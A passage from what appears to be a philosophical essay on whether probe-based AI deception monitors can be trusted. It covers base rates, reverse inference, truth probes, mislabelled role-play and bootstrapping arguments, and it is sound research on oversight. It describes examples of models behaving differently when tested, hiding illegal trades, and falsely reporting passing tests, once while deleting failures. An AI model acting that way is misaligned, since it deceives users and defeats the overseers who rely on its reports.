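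However, the premise can be about the alarms' track record instead of the base rate. An analyst might know only that nine in ten of last year's alarms were right. She could then justifiably believe a new one without knowing the detection rate, the false-positive rate or the base rate, because the record already reflects all three. She does need reason to think that alarms like this one, in this company, are mostly right. Her justification is still mediate in Pryor's sense, because it rests partly on justification for believing something about other transcripts.

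The monitor's engineers could also take the base rate into account for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes accounts on which measuring something means assigning values to parameters in a model of the measurement process, which can be statistical. On such an account, the engineers' model can include the base rate, and the panel can show "91 per cent". She then doesn't need an opinion about how common deception is. But if deception becomes rarer, the panel will go on showing 91 per cent until somebody changes the model, so she needs some reason to think that somebody would.

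## Does a detected signal show that the system is in the named state?

A monitor's estimate of a 91 per cent chance of deception is only as reliable as the transcript labels it is based on. So far we have assumed that those labels were correct, but a label like "deceptive" describes what a model believes and intends, and nobody can check a model's intentions the way a mechanic can look in a fuel tank. A monitor could match its makers' labels perfectly and still be detecting something other than deception.

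The claim that a probe has found deception in a model can mean any of three things. It can mean that deception is *decodable*, so the label can be predicted from the model's activations. It can mean that the model *uses* what the probe decodes, so its later computations depend on it. Or it can mean that the model is in the *psychological state* the label names and is actually deceiving somebody. A property can be decodable without being used, and the model can use it without being in the state the label names.

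### What decoding shows

A language model's input and weights determine its activations, so a probe can't find information in them that came from anywhere else. *Before the Choice*, a proposal for studying how models represent what they are about to do, therefore treats the question as how a model represents and organises existing information (*Before the Choice*, 2026). A successful probe shows that the model has arranged some information so that a classifier can extract it. But a flexible enough classifier can also learn the task from its own training examples, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model.

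In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a *control task*. Suppose researchers have trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. They then train a second probe on the same activations, but give each word an arbitrary label, such as 3 for "cat" and 17 for "run". There is no reason for the model to represent these labels, so the second probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called a probe *selective* if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task. A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on the real task is much less impressive if the same kind of probe gets 92 per cent on the control.

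*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used this check on a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At two places in the model, probes for the relation between two words were accurate and selective, while probes for the final answer were only moderately accurate and had low selectivity. This suggests that the model computes the relation between the words before using it to reach an answer.

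A selective probe can still decode something that makes no difference to the model. A passenger can tell roughly how fast a car is going from its engine noise, though nothing in the car uses the noise. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can accurately decode properties of sentences that a model doesn't need for its task. The same happens in brains, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person will classify the object.

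### Testing for use

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change or remove it and watch what the model does. The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello using only sequences of moves. They then successfully trained probes to identify what was on each square of the board from the network's activations.

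Next, the researchers edited the activations so that, for example, a probe that had indicated a black disc on square e4 now indicated a white one. The network then chose moves that suited a board with a white disc on e4. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves, partly because the researchers could predict from the rules of Othello which moves should change. There are no comparable rules for how a model's behavior should change if someone removes its intention to deceive.

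Even in Othello, the edit doesn't settle how best to describe what the network represents. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers get very different results if they label the squares relative to the player whose turn it is instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so a probe's maker may choose the more familiar one without noticing that the network uses a different one.

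Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits, so the first result alone would have exaggerated the region's importance. Researchers can make the opposite mistake with language models, where later components sometimes compensate for a disabled one, so a component that normally has a large effect may seem to have none.

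In *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues reported an intervention that had no success. They studied *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact, in seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from its activations which answers would be wrong. The probes predicted errors moderately well at best, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73.

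They then tried to correct the wrong answers by *steering*, which means adding something to a model's activations while it runs. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, which gives a direction v. Just before the model began its answer, they changed its activations x to

x + αv

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. They tried three strengths in each direction. Not one wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

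Roy and colleagues consider it possible that the models don't use what the probes detect, but they also say that their intervention may have been too crude, since it pushed the activations at only one layer and one point in the text. A third explanation is possible because they don't report checking whether the models had the right answers to give. A probe may detect that a model lacks the answer, and pushing its activations towards those that accompany right answers wouldn't supply the missing fact.

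If a model used a signal of its own ignorance, the effect might show up in how often it hedged or declined to answer, which this experiment didn't measure. The result is good evidence against relying on this kind of steering to correct errors, but much weaker evidence that the models don't use the signal.

A signal that a model doesn't use can still be evidence about the model's state. Blushing is evidence of embarrassment, though people don't use their blushes to decide what to do. If activations of a certain kind reliably accompanied deception as a by-product, an analyst could learn about deception from them. She would be mistaken only if she took the by-product for the state itself. (For hallucinations, there was a better sign to go by. In five of the seven models, the probabilities that the model gave its own words ranked wrong answers better than the probe did.)

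### Reverse inference

Brain researchers have a name for reasoning from a signal back to a mental process. In a typical brain-imaging experiment, people do something that involves a known process, such as reading, and the researchers record which regions become active. In *reverse inference*, someone sees that a region is active and concludes that the process is taking place. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analysed how much support this reasoning provides. If M is the mental process and A the activity,

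P(M | A) = P(A | M)·P(M) / (P(A | M)·P(M) + P(A | not M)·P(not M))

Bayes' rule applies to brain activity as it does to the alarm. Poldrack's point concerned P(A | not M), the chance of seeing the activity when the process is absent. Activity supports a conclusion about a process only so far as it is selective for that process. Suppose a region is active in 90 per cent of cases with the process and 80 per cent of cases without it. If the probability of the process was 50 per cent beforehand, seeing the activity raises it only to 53 per cent, however often experiments have found that the process activates the region.

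Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language processing. People have associated the region with language since the nineteenth century, and the link is one of the most famous between a brain region and a mental ability. In a database of published experiments, the area was active in about 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of the others. Someone who started with even odds and saw activity there should therefore have made only a modest increase in the probability of language processing, from 50 to about 69 per cent.

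A deception probe has the same weakness if its makers tested it only against plain honest answers. It might also give high scores when a model writes a crime novel, summarises a fraud trial, or follows an instruction that conflicts with its usual behaviour. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, but 60 per cent of fiction. If half the transcripts are deceptive and half are fiction, only 61 per cent of its alarms are right. The makers can measure selectivity only against alternatives they have thought of and can recognise.

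Poldrack's database recorded what people were doing, and he assumed in his calculation that a task classed as linguistic involved language processing. That assumption is safe for reading, but it is much less safe to assume that a model deceives someone whenever a researcher gives it a prompt designed to make it deceive.

### Probing for belief

Lying means saying something you believe is false, so a lie detector that uses a model's activations has to detect what the model believes. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods that seemed to do this. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained classifiers on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had looked, without using labels, for a way to assign probabilities to sentences so that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation were consistent, as a believer's should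 be.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had not picked up truth, but may have picked up something closer to whether the words in a sentence belong together.

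Burns and colleagues' method also failed on negated sentences. A deeper problem is that many properties besides truth are consistent in the way the method requires. For example, if most Westerners believe a sentence, they generally don't believe its negation.

Later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in larger models that separate true from false statements across different datasets. They could change whether a model treated a statement as true by editing its activations along these directions. Lennart Bürger and colleagues then found two directions, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

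Their finding suggests how the earlier probes could have failed. In simplified form, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, so it mixes them and gives a score of

t·(g + p·s)

where g is the strength of the general direction and s the strength of the one that depends on negation. Affirmative statements score t·(g + s), which separates true from false very well. Negated ones score t·(g − s). If g and s are about equal, the probe can only guess, and if s is larger, it gets negated statements backwards. Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction also works for new statements on topics the probe hasn't seen.

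This is progress on detecting truth, but it doesn't show that the probe detects belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can test probes only on settled questions, because they need to know the answers. True statements about settled questions also tend to be accepted by scientists and easy to verify online, so a probe that detects any one of these properties would pass the same tests.

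Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like:

| Criterion | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers decode is mostly right on matters where the model should know the facts | Frequent errors about capital cities |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Different results for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
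| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A method that works for numbers but not for places |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | Editing the representation never affects what the model writes |

A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees. To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on that representation the way people rely on beliefs.

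Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues on a form of coherence alone. Requiring all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria is much more demanding, but a representation of what experts accept might still meet them all in a model that has learned to write like an expert. Herrmann and Levinstein present the criteria as conditions for when it is useful to call a representation a belief, and they allow that current models may have no representation that meets them.

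### Why deception lacks an answer key

People who build deception monitors need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have them. They mean examples of *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something.

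Many misleading acts are not strategic. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A researcher needs to know what the deceiver would have done if its audience had believed something different before calling an act strategic deception.

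Role-play makes labelling harder. In one prompt from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, hides his racing pulse and gives the president his word that everything is secure. MASK's procedure would label this as dishonest, although a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like these, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher, though they acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted that answer.

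In another popular test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that can trade illegally on a tip and then hide this from its boss. If it hides the trade, it could be deceiving the boss or going along with a story in which a bot deceives its boss, and it might write the same words in both cases.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing nearly always ended the performances in MASK, and Gemini was less persistent when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who labels its statement "I am Qwen" a lie is mislabelling an honest mistake.

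Such mislabelled examples can make a bad monitor look better than a good one. Suppose a trial has 200 transcripts labelled deceptive, but half are actually role-play. A perfect deception monitor would flag only 100, for a detection rate of 50 per cent. A monitor that couldn't tell deception from role-play would flag all 200 and get 100 per cent.

Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to how people work out what others think. People who know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often make a good guess at the third. A dog that creeps towards an unattended sandwich wants food, so its behaviour shows what it believes about the sandwich. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. In ordinary conversation, the model also does little except talk, so there may be no separate action to compare with its words.

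Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods instead of deception, which avoids questions about intentions but not about belief or role-play. Researchers can also label transcripts by reading the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. If the reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But if researchers label every other transcript honest, a monitor that detects only written plans will seem to detect all deception.

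Models give better evidence when they act as well as talk. In the invented case of the coding model, a log showed two failed tests, but the model told the user that every test had passed. Nothing in the session suggested that this was part of a story. The model might have misread the log, but that would be much less plausible if it had also deleted the two failures before reporting. Smith and colleagues expect such cases to be more useful than invented conversations, though they warn that real behaviour also has many possible explanations. They say researchers can't yet test whether probes trained on role-play work on strategic deception, but they don't claim that such probes will fail.

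### Reading minds from the inside

Chalmers is more hopeful about learning what a system thinks from its internal workings. He proposes *thought logging*, in which an instrument would keep a running list of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain move will win. The instrument would have to identify attitudes as well as topics, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though both represent earthquakes.

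Chalmers thinks it should be possible to work out a system's attitudes because philosophers have theories of what gives an internal state its content. Most of these theories appeal to the information the state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. Working out the attitudes would require a complete theory, full knowledge of the system's computations, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. He admits that nobody has such a theory. He also says that probes rely mainly on information, have to be trained on examples with known answers, and don't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

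Even if thought logging succeeded, it would derive its entries from computational facts using a theory. Chalmers's programme therefore doesn't support the view that readings reveal mental states without inference. He also suggests a less demanding notion of an attitude, on which even a thermostat has goals. A monitor could more easily detect "deception" in this weaker sense, but an analyst who wants to know whether the model tried to mislead a customer means something stronger by the word.

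Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should start from behaviour, observed in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely *accepting* it. A lawyer may proceed as if her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across settings, whereas what a person accepts can change with what is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can make such a fine distinction, since a representation of either kind could affect what a model writes and fit with its other representations.

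A defender of probes could reply that researchers can vary the stakes while recording activations. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for this would be its own research task, which is more a practical difficulty than an objection in principle. They also accept that internal mechanisms are worth studying. Chalmers counts a system's inputs and outputs among the facts an interpreter may use, along with what it would do in other conditions. So he and Friedman and Duede disagree more about how much internal evidence can add than about whether behaviour matters.

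An internal signal could add most where behaviour is least informative. A model that detects a test may behave just like an honest one until the test is over, a problem Friedman and Duede recognise when they discuss models that detect observation. Researchers would still have to establish what the signal means from cases where behaviour reveals the model's state. But they might then be able to use the signal in cases where behaviour doesn't reveal it. Thermoscopes were similarly first checked against people's sensations and eventually used to correct them.

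Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter limit on what observation can show. They use a "ladder" of questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association*: do certain activations go with refusing? If so, researchers may say that they can decode refusal from those activations, but not that the model computes refusal there.
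- *Intervention*: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they may say that this intervention works under the conditions they tested. They may not say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal.
- *Counterfactuals*: on one particular prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence for one claim about a signal doesn't by itself support a stronger claim. For example, if activations predict refusal, they may help cause it, or something earlier in the model may cause both. We can't tell which from observation alone.

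This objection is serious for anyone who concludes from a probe's accuracy that a model uses what the probe decodes. It is less serious for the analyst, because her belief is about deception, not about what the activations cause. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though it doesn't cause the fire. If high scores accompanied deception often enough in sessions like hers, that association could justify her belief. But someone would first have had to establish it using cases of real deception, which raises the problem of labels again. She would also have less reason to expect the association to hold in new circumstances if she didn't know why it holds, and this is the danger that most concerns Joshi and colleagues.

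### Can the makers draw the inference once?

A monitor's makers might settle in advance what a high score means, as a fuel gauge's makers do for its needle, so that the analyst could read deception directly off the panel.

A probe's makers can settle in advance how a score relates to the activations, since the arithmetic connecting them is the same in every session. They can also test by intervention whether a model uses what the probe decodes, though they may have to repeat the test when the model changes. Deception is harder to settle in advance, both because labelled examples are lacking and because the other possible explanations vary between sessions. For example, a model's false report that its code passed all the tests may be a lie if the user wanted working software, but it would be part of the game if the user had asked the model to play a careless programmer in a training exercise.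 The makers could add a second probe for role-play, but they would need correctly labelled examples for that too.

If they overcame all this, the analyst could form her belief without inference, but her justification would still be mediate. It would depend on her having reason to think that the makers had connected scores with deception correctly and that the connection held in her session. If she learned that they had labelled their examples at random, she would lose her reason to believe that the model was deceiving anyone, even though the reading would be the same.

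Defining "deception" as a state that produces scores above 0.9 would remove this dependence only for that new sense of the word. Anyone who understood the definition could go from such a score to the state without a further premise, but nothing would follow about whether the model meant to mislead the user. To conclude that it did, an analyst would need some reason to connect the new sense with the ordinary one, which is the inference the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

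For a reliabilist, the lack of labelled examples doesn't make the analyst's belief unjustified, since an instrument can be reliable before anyone has tested it. But without those examples, reliabilists don't have good grounds for saying that the belief is justified.

There may also be cases where reliability doesn't apply. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps people predict its behaviour, and they accept that several attributions may sometimes predict equally well. If "it was lying" and "it was playing along" both fit everything a model would do, there may be no fact about which is correct. The monitor's verdict would then be neither right nor wrong, so nobody could count it when measuring the monitor's reliability.

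## How can an instrument be shown to be reliable without relying on its own readings?

Anyone who thinks the analyst needs a reason to trust her monitor has to say where she could get one. The monitor's past alarms can't provide it if her only way of telling whether an alarm was right is to believe it. Jonathan Vogel made this point in 2000 with the example of a driver called Roxanne. Titelbaum sets out the example step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*.

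Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One day she looks at it and comes to believe three things:

1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So, on this occasion, the gauge matches the tank.

She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads. After many days she concludes that the gauge has matched the tank every time and is therefore reliable.

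Reliabilists, who hold that a belief's justification depends on how reliably it was formed, seem bound to accept every step of Roxanne's reasoning. Her eyesight is reliable, so her belief about what the gauge reads is justified. The gauge is reliable, so her belief about how full the tank is is justified too. The match follows from those two beliefs, and a long run of matches is normally good evidence of reliability. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge, because her record would be just as perfect if it had been stuck on "F" since she bought the car. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. The visitor could do the same with the monitor by writing down, after each alarm, that the model was deceiving someone and that the monitor was right.

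A version of the trick works with only one reading. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, describes someone who reads 73 degrees on a thermometer, believes the room is at 73, and deduces that the landlord hasn't rigged the thermometer to show 73 falsely. An analyst could similarly conclude from an alarm that the model is deceiving the user, and then deduce that the alarm isn't false.

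Roger White showed in 2006 what is wrong with this in terms of probability. Let A be the proposition that the alarm has gone off, and F the proposition that it has gone off for an honest transcript. Since F can't be true unless A is,

P(F | A) = P(F) / P(A)

which is never less than P(F). Hearing an alarm therefore can't make a false alarm less likely. With the monitor from the running example, which flags 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 1 per cent of honest ones, and with one transcript in a thousand deceptive, the chance that a given transcript will set off a false alarm is about 1 per cent beforehand. Once the alarm has gone off, the chance that it is false is 91 per cent. If the analyst has good reason to think it isn't false, she didn't get that reason from the alarm.

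### What easy knowledge costs

Vogel aimed his example at reliabilists, but Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, argues that many of their opponents have the same problem. The problem affects every view on which a source can justify a belief before the believer has justification for thinking the source reliable, including Pryor's dogmatism, on which a perceptual experience by itself justifies belief.

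Cohen imagines testing his own colour vision as someone holds up coloured cards. The first looks red to him, so he believes it is red and notes that it both looks red and is red. After enough cards, he infers that his colour vision is reliable. But he knew before he started that he would count every card as a success, so the test can't have confirmed anything. Cohen has called this the problem of easy knowledge, because reliability would be far too easy to establish this way.

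Immediate justification can't depend on justification for believing that the instrument works. Anyone who holds that a reading of 0.93 *immediately* justifies the belief that a model is deceiving a user must therefore accept that someone could justifiably conclude the monitor is reliable from a record of its own readings, or else say which step in that reasoning the person isn't entitled to take. Pryor avoids this commitment for fuel gauges because he thinks they never give immediate justification, but he doesn't avoid it for colour vision.

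### A test that could not have failed

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation had no possible downside. He calls an investigation of some proposition p *no-lose* if three conditions hold at the start:

- The investigator has no justification for p.
- She knows that she won't end up with justification for denying p.
- She knows that if p is true, she will end up with justification for p.

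He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in some odd cases, such as when the investigator expects to forget part of her evidence. In his example, a king hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man and wants to know whether it is true. He orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has made any and with convincing lies if he hasn't. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

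Before a company tests a monitor, it can therefore ask what result would count against the monitor. Suppose its staff check alarms by rereading each flagged transcript with the score on the screen, and they usually judge ambiguous passages deceptive because the score is high. Their agreement with the monitor is then little better evidence of reliability than Roxanne's notebook.

Titelbaum describes a few ways a theory can rule out no-lose investigations without giving up on justification. It can deny *closure*, the principle that people have justification for whatever follows from things they are justified in believing. It can follow Crispin Wright in saying that people are entitled to trust basic sources, such as perception, without having earned the right. Or it can hold that people are always in a position to tell when they lack justification. Roxanne can't tell whether her gauge is giving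 her justification, so reliabilists who keep closure have trouble ruling out such investigations.

Titelbaum thinks dogmatists escape the objection, since someone who doesn't seem to see a hand can notice that she doesn't. But this hardly answers Cohen. If colour experiences justify beliefs whether or not they are accurate, someone testing her colour vision can be sure in advance that she will "pass", even if she mixes up red and green.

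### Blocking the argument at a later step

Other philosophers let Roxanne believe that the tank is full but try to stop her from concluding that the gauge is reliable. Vogel would forbid using a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen objects that the last step needn't be a generalisation from past successes. Suppose an oracle tells him that if his colour vision ever works ten times in a row, it is reliable. Once he believes that it has worked ten times in a row, he can deduce that it is reliable. Vogel must either forbid this obvious deduction or allow a result as absurd as the original one.

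Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks Roxanne goes wrong much earlier. He compares her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. This is plainly a bad way to find out, but according to Barnett, it is no worse than asking the stranger about anything else. Raymond has no reason to think that the man is a knight, so he shouldn't take his word for anything. In the same way, Roxanne wasn't justified in believing that the tank was full.

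Barnett's diagnosis is the simplest, and it seems right for instruments. If Roxanne were justified in believing on the first day that the tank was full, she should also be justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day, since it read "full". After ten such days, it would be very strange for her to accept that the gauge had made no mistakes and still have no opinion about whether it was reliable.

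A reliabilist can say that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process, because people could use it to "confirm" any gauge, and many gauges are bad. Briesen defends this reply in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. The reply needs a principle for treating the relevant process as bootstrapping in general rather than, say, bootstrapping from a good gauge. Briesen answers that reliabilists already need such a principle to solve the generality problem. That is fair, but the principle, once found, may not give the answer they want here.

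The reply also has to explain how a chain of reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Jonathan Weisberg has suggested that an inference fails if it uses an intermediate conclusion to reach something that the original evidence didn't support. "The gauge reads F" is no evidence that the gauge is accurate, so Roxanne can't get from one to the other through a belief about the tank. Cohen points out that this would prevent her from concluding even that today's reading matches the tank, although that follows directly from two things she is allowed to believe, that the gauge reads F and that the tank is full. Similarly, the visitor could be justified in believing that the model is deceiving someone and that the monitor indicates this, but oddly not that the monitor is right.

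### Demanding a reason first

One could avoid all this by saying that a source never justifies anything until one has independent reason to trust it. Melchior shows that if this applies to every source, it leads to an endless series of checks. To learn the temperature from one thermometer, a person would first have to know that it was reliable, perhaps by checking it against a second. She would then need to check the second against a third, and so on. Nobody can complete such a series, so it seems that nobody could know anything.

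Letting beliefs support one another doesn't obviously help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that a coherentist may say Roxanne's beliefs about her tank and her gauge become justified together once they fit well enough. But she can still arrive at beliefs that fit this well by reading the gauge and recording its readings in a notebook.

Cohen argues that people can have reason to trust their senses before they use them, a solution that *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* examines. Someone can suppose that a card looks red, infer within that supposition that it is red, and conclude without looking at anything that if the card looks red, it probably is. In *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) develops a different solution that he thinks dogmatists can accept. Even if one of these solutions works for the senses,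 it would be very surprising if anyone could learn by reasoning alone that high scores from a particular probe correlate with deception.

Ernest Sosa holds that people are justified by default in trusting their senses but need a rational basis for trusting instruments. Melchior objects that it is hard to find an argument for drawing the line there. But people can check an instrument by other means, as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, and they can't do that for their senses as a whole.

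The dipstick works because there is another way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. For some quantities there is no other way, or none yet.

### Thermometers before there were thermometers

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how scientists came to trust thermometers when they had nothing better to check them against. They started with thermoscopes, which show that something has become warmer or colder but don't give a number. To make a numerical scale, they needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water was a promising candidate, but checking that it always happens at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer.

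Scientists corrected a fixed point for thermometers, the boiling point of water, with the help of an instrument that had no scale. They repeatedly put a sealed tube of liquid into boiling water to see whether the liquid always rose to the same mark. The level varied slightly with the air pressure, and Jean-André De Luc found that water with the air removed could get well above its usual boiling point without boiling. In 1777, a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water, which was much steadier, at a stated air pressure.

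It was harder to show that a thermometer was reliable between its fixed points. If a maker marks the freezing and boiling points on a tube of mercury and divides the space between them into a hundred equal parts, he assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. A tube of alcohol marked in the same way agrees with the mercury at both ends but not in the middle. To find out which liquid expands evenly, the maker would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, and for that he would need a thermometer he already trusted.

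In the 1840s, Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he filled them at different pressures, so he preferred them, without having to assume that air expands evenly.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, describes a process that Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists adopt a practice, use it to find faults in that same practice, and replace it with a better one. For example, thermoscopes led people to accept that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel cooler in summer. Chang takes this process to support a form of coherentism that allows for progress. Later thermometers are better by standards such as consistency and precision, but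 nobody can check independently of the whole practice whether their readings correspond to the real temperature.

Isaac accepts the history but thinks it is compatible with realism. When methods that rest on different theories give the same number, he argues, the agreement can't be due to what is peculiar to each theory. Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance, from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge on oil drops led to nearly the same figure, though the jiggling only interfered with his work. Isaac concludes that the number reflects something stable in the world, even if scientists later have to revise their account of what that is.

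On either interpretation, thermometry differs from Roxanne's reasoning because thermometers could fail its tests, and Regnault's mercury thermometers did. Makers of deception monitors can apply his standard by training several probes on different examples and checking whether they agree on new transcripts, which doesn't require anyone to know which transcripts are deceptive. Disagreement would be a bad sign, but agreement would show only that the probes measure the same thing, which might be role-play instead of deception.

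The analogy is weaker in other respects. Isaac limits his argument to measurements on scales where the distances between values are meaningful, which excludes procedures that only categorize or rank things. A deception score currently only categorizes or ranks. Nobody has found a situation that everyone agrees produces the same state of deception every time, as steam did for temperature.

### Why believe what a microscope shows?

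In 1800, Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of living tissues, wouldn't allow a microscope in his laboratory. According to Ian Hacking in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), this was sensible because the microscopes of the time mostly showed faults in their own lenses. In the 1860s people still seriously debated whether the globules they saw were in the tissue or in the instrument, and they turned out to be in the instrument. Hacking's explanation of what changed has little to do with the theory of optics, which most biologists know only slightly.

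Part of his answer is that people can act on what they see under a microscope. A biologist injecting fluid into part of a cell can watch the glass needle jerk through the cell wall and the fluid ooze from its tip as she turns a screw. If she bursts the cell, she sees that too. Because she can see the effects of what she does, she would find it very hard to believe that the cell wall is an optical artifact.

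The counterpart in interpretability is to change a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as expected, as in the experiment that altered a network's record of an Othello board. But while the biologist made the needle and knows what it is, a researcher who pushes activations along a probe's own direction is relying on the probe to locate the state. If the model's behaviour changes, the researcher has learned that the direction affects it, but could still be wrong about what the direction represents.

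Tim Hua and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model with 49 billion weights to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it was being tested but not in ordinary use. Then they pushed its activations in a direction associated with ordinary use. The model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was a test. They had found the direction in the original model, before the extra training, so it couldn't have come from the habit they were trying to change.

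Hacking also argues from agreement between different instruments. Electron microscopes show small dots, known as dense bodies, in blood platelets. The dots could have been artefacts, so his colleague Richard Skaer looked at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope. He expected to prove that the dots weren't real, but they were in the same places in both sets of pictures. The two instruments depend on unrelated physical processes, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

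People could be convinced by this agreement without knowing what dense bodies were. That is a strength of the argument, but it also limits what similar agreement could show about a model. If a probe and a very different method pick out the same transcripts, they have probably found something real in those transcripts, but their agreement doesn't show that it is deception. The best check on a probe is a method that uses neither the activations nor the probe's training labels, such as comparing what the model told the user with the log of what it did.

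The third argument concerns the tiny metal grids that microscopists use to find their place on a slide. Someone draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, and a machine shrinks it photographically until it is barely visible. Through a microscope, one sees the same grid and letters. Hacking says he knows the image is accurate because people made the grid that way.

A critic could ask how Hacking knows that the shrinking worked, since he checks the result with a microscope. Hacking answers that a dozen kinds of microscope, using unrelated processes, all show the letters. To doubt the result, one would have to believe that the shrinking had produced something else and that every instrument happened to make it look like the original drawing.

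### Models with a known secret

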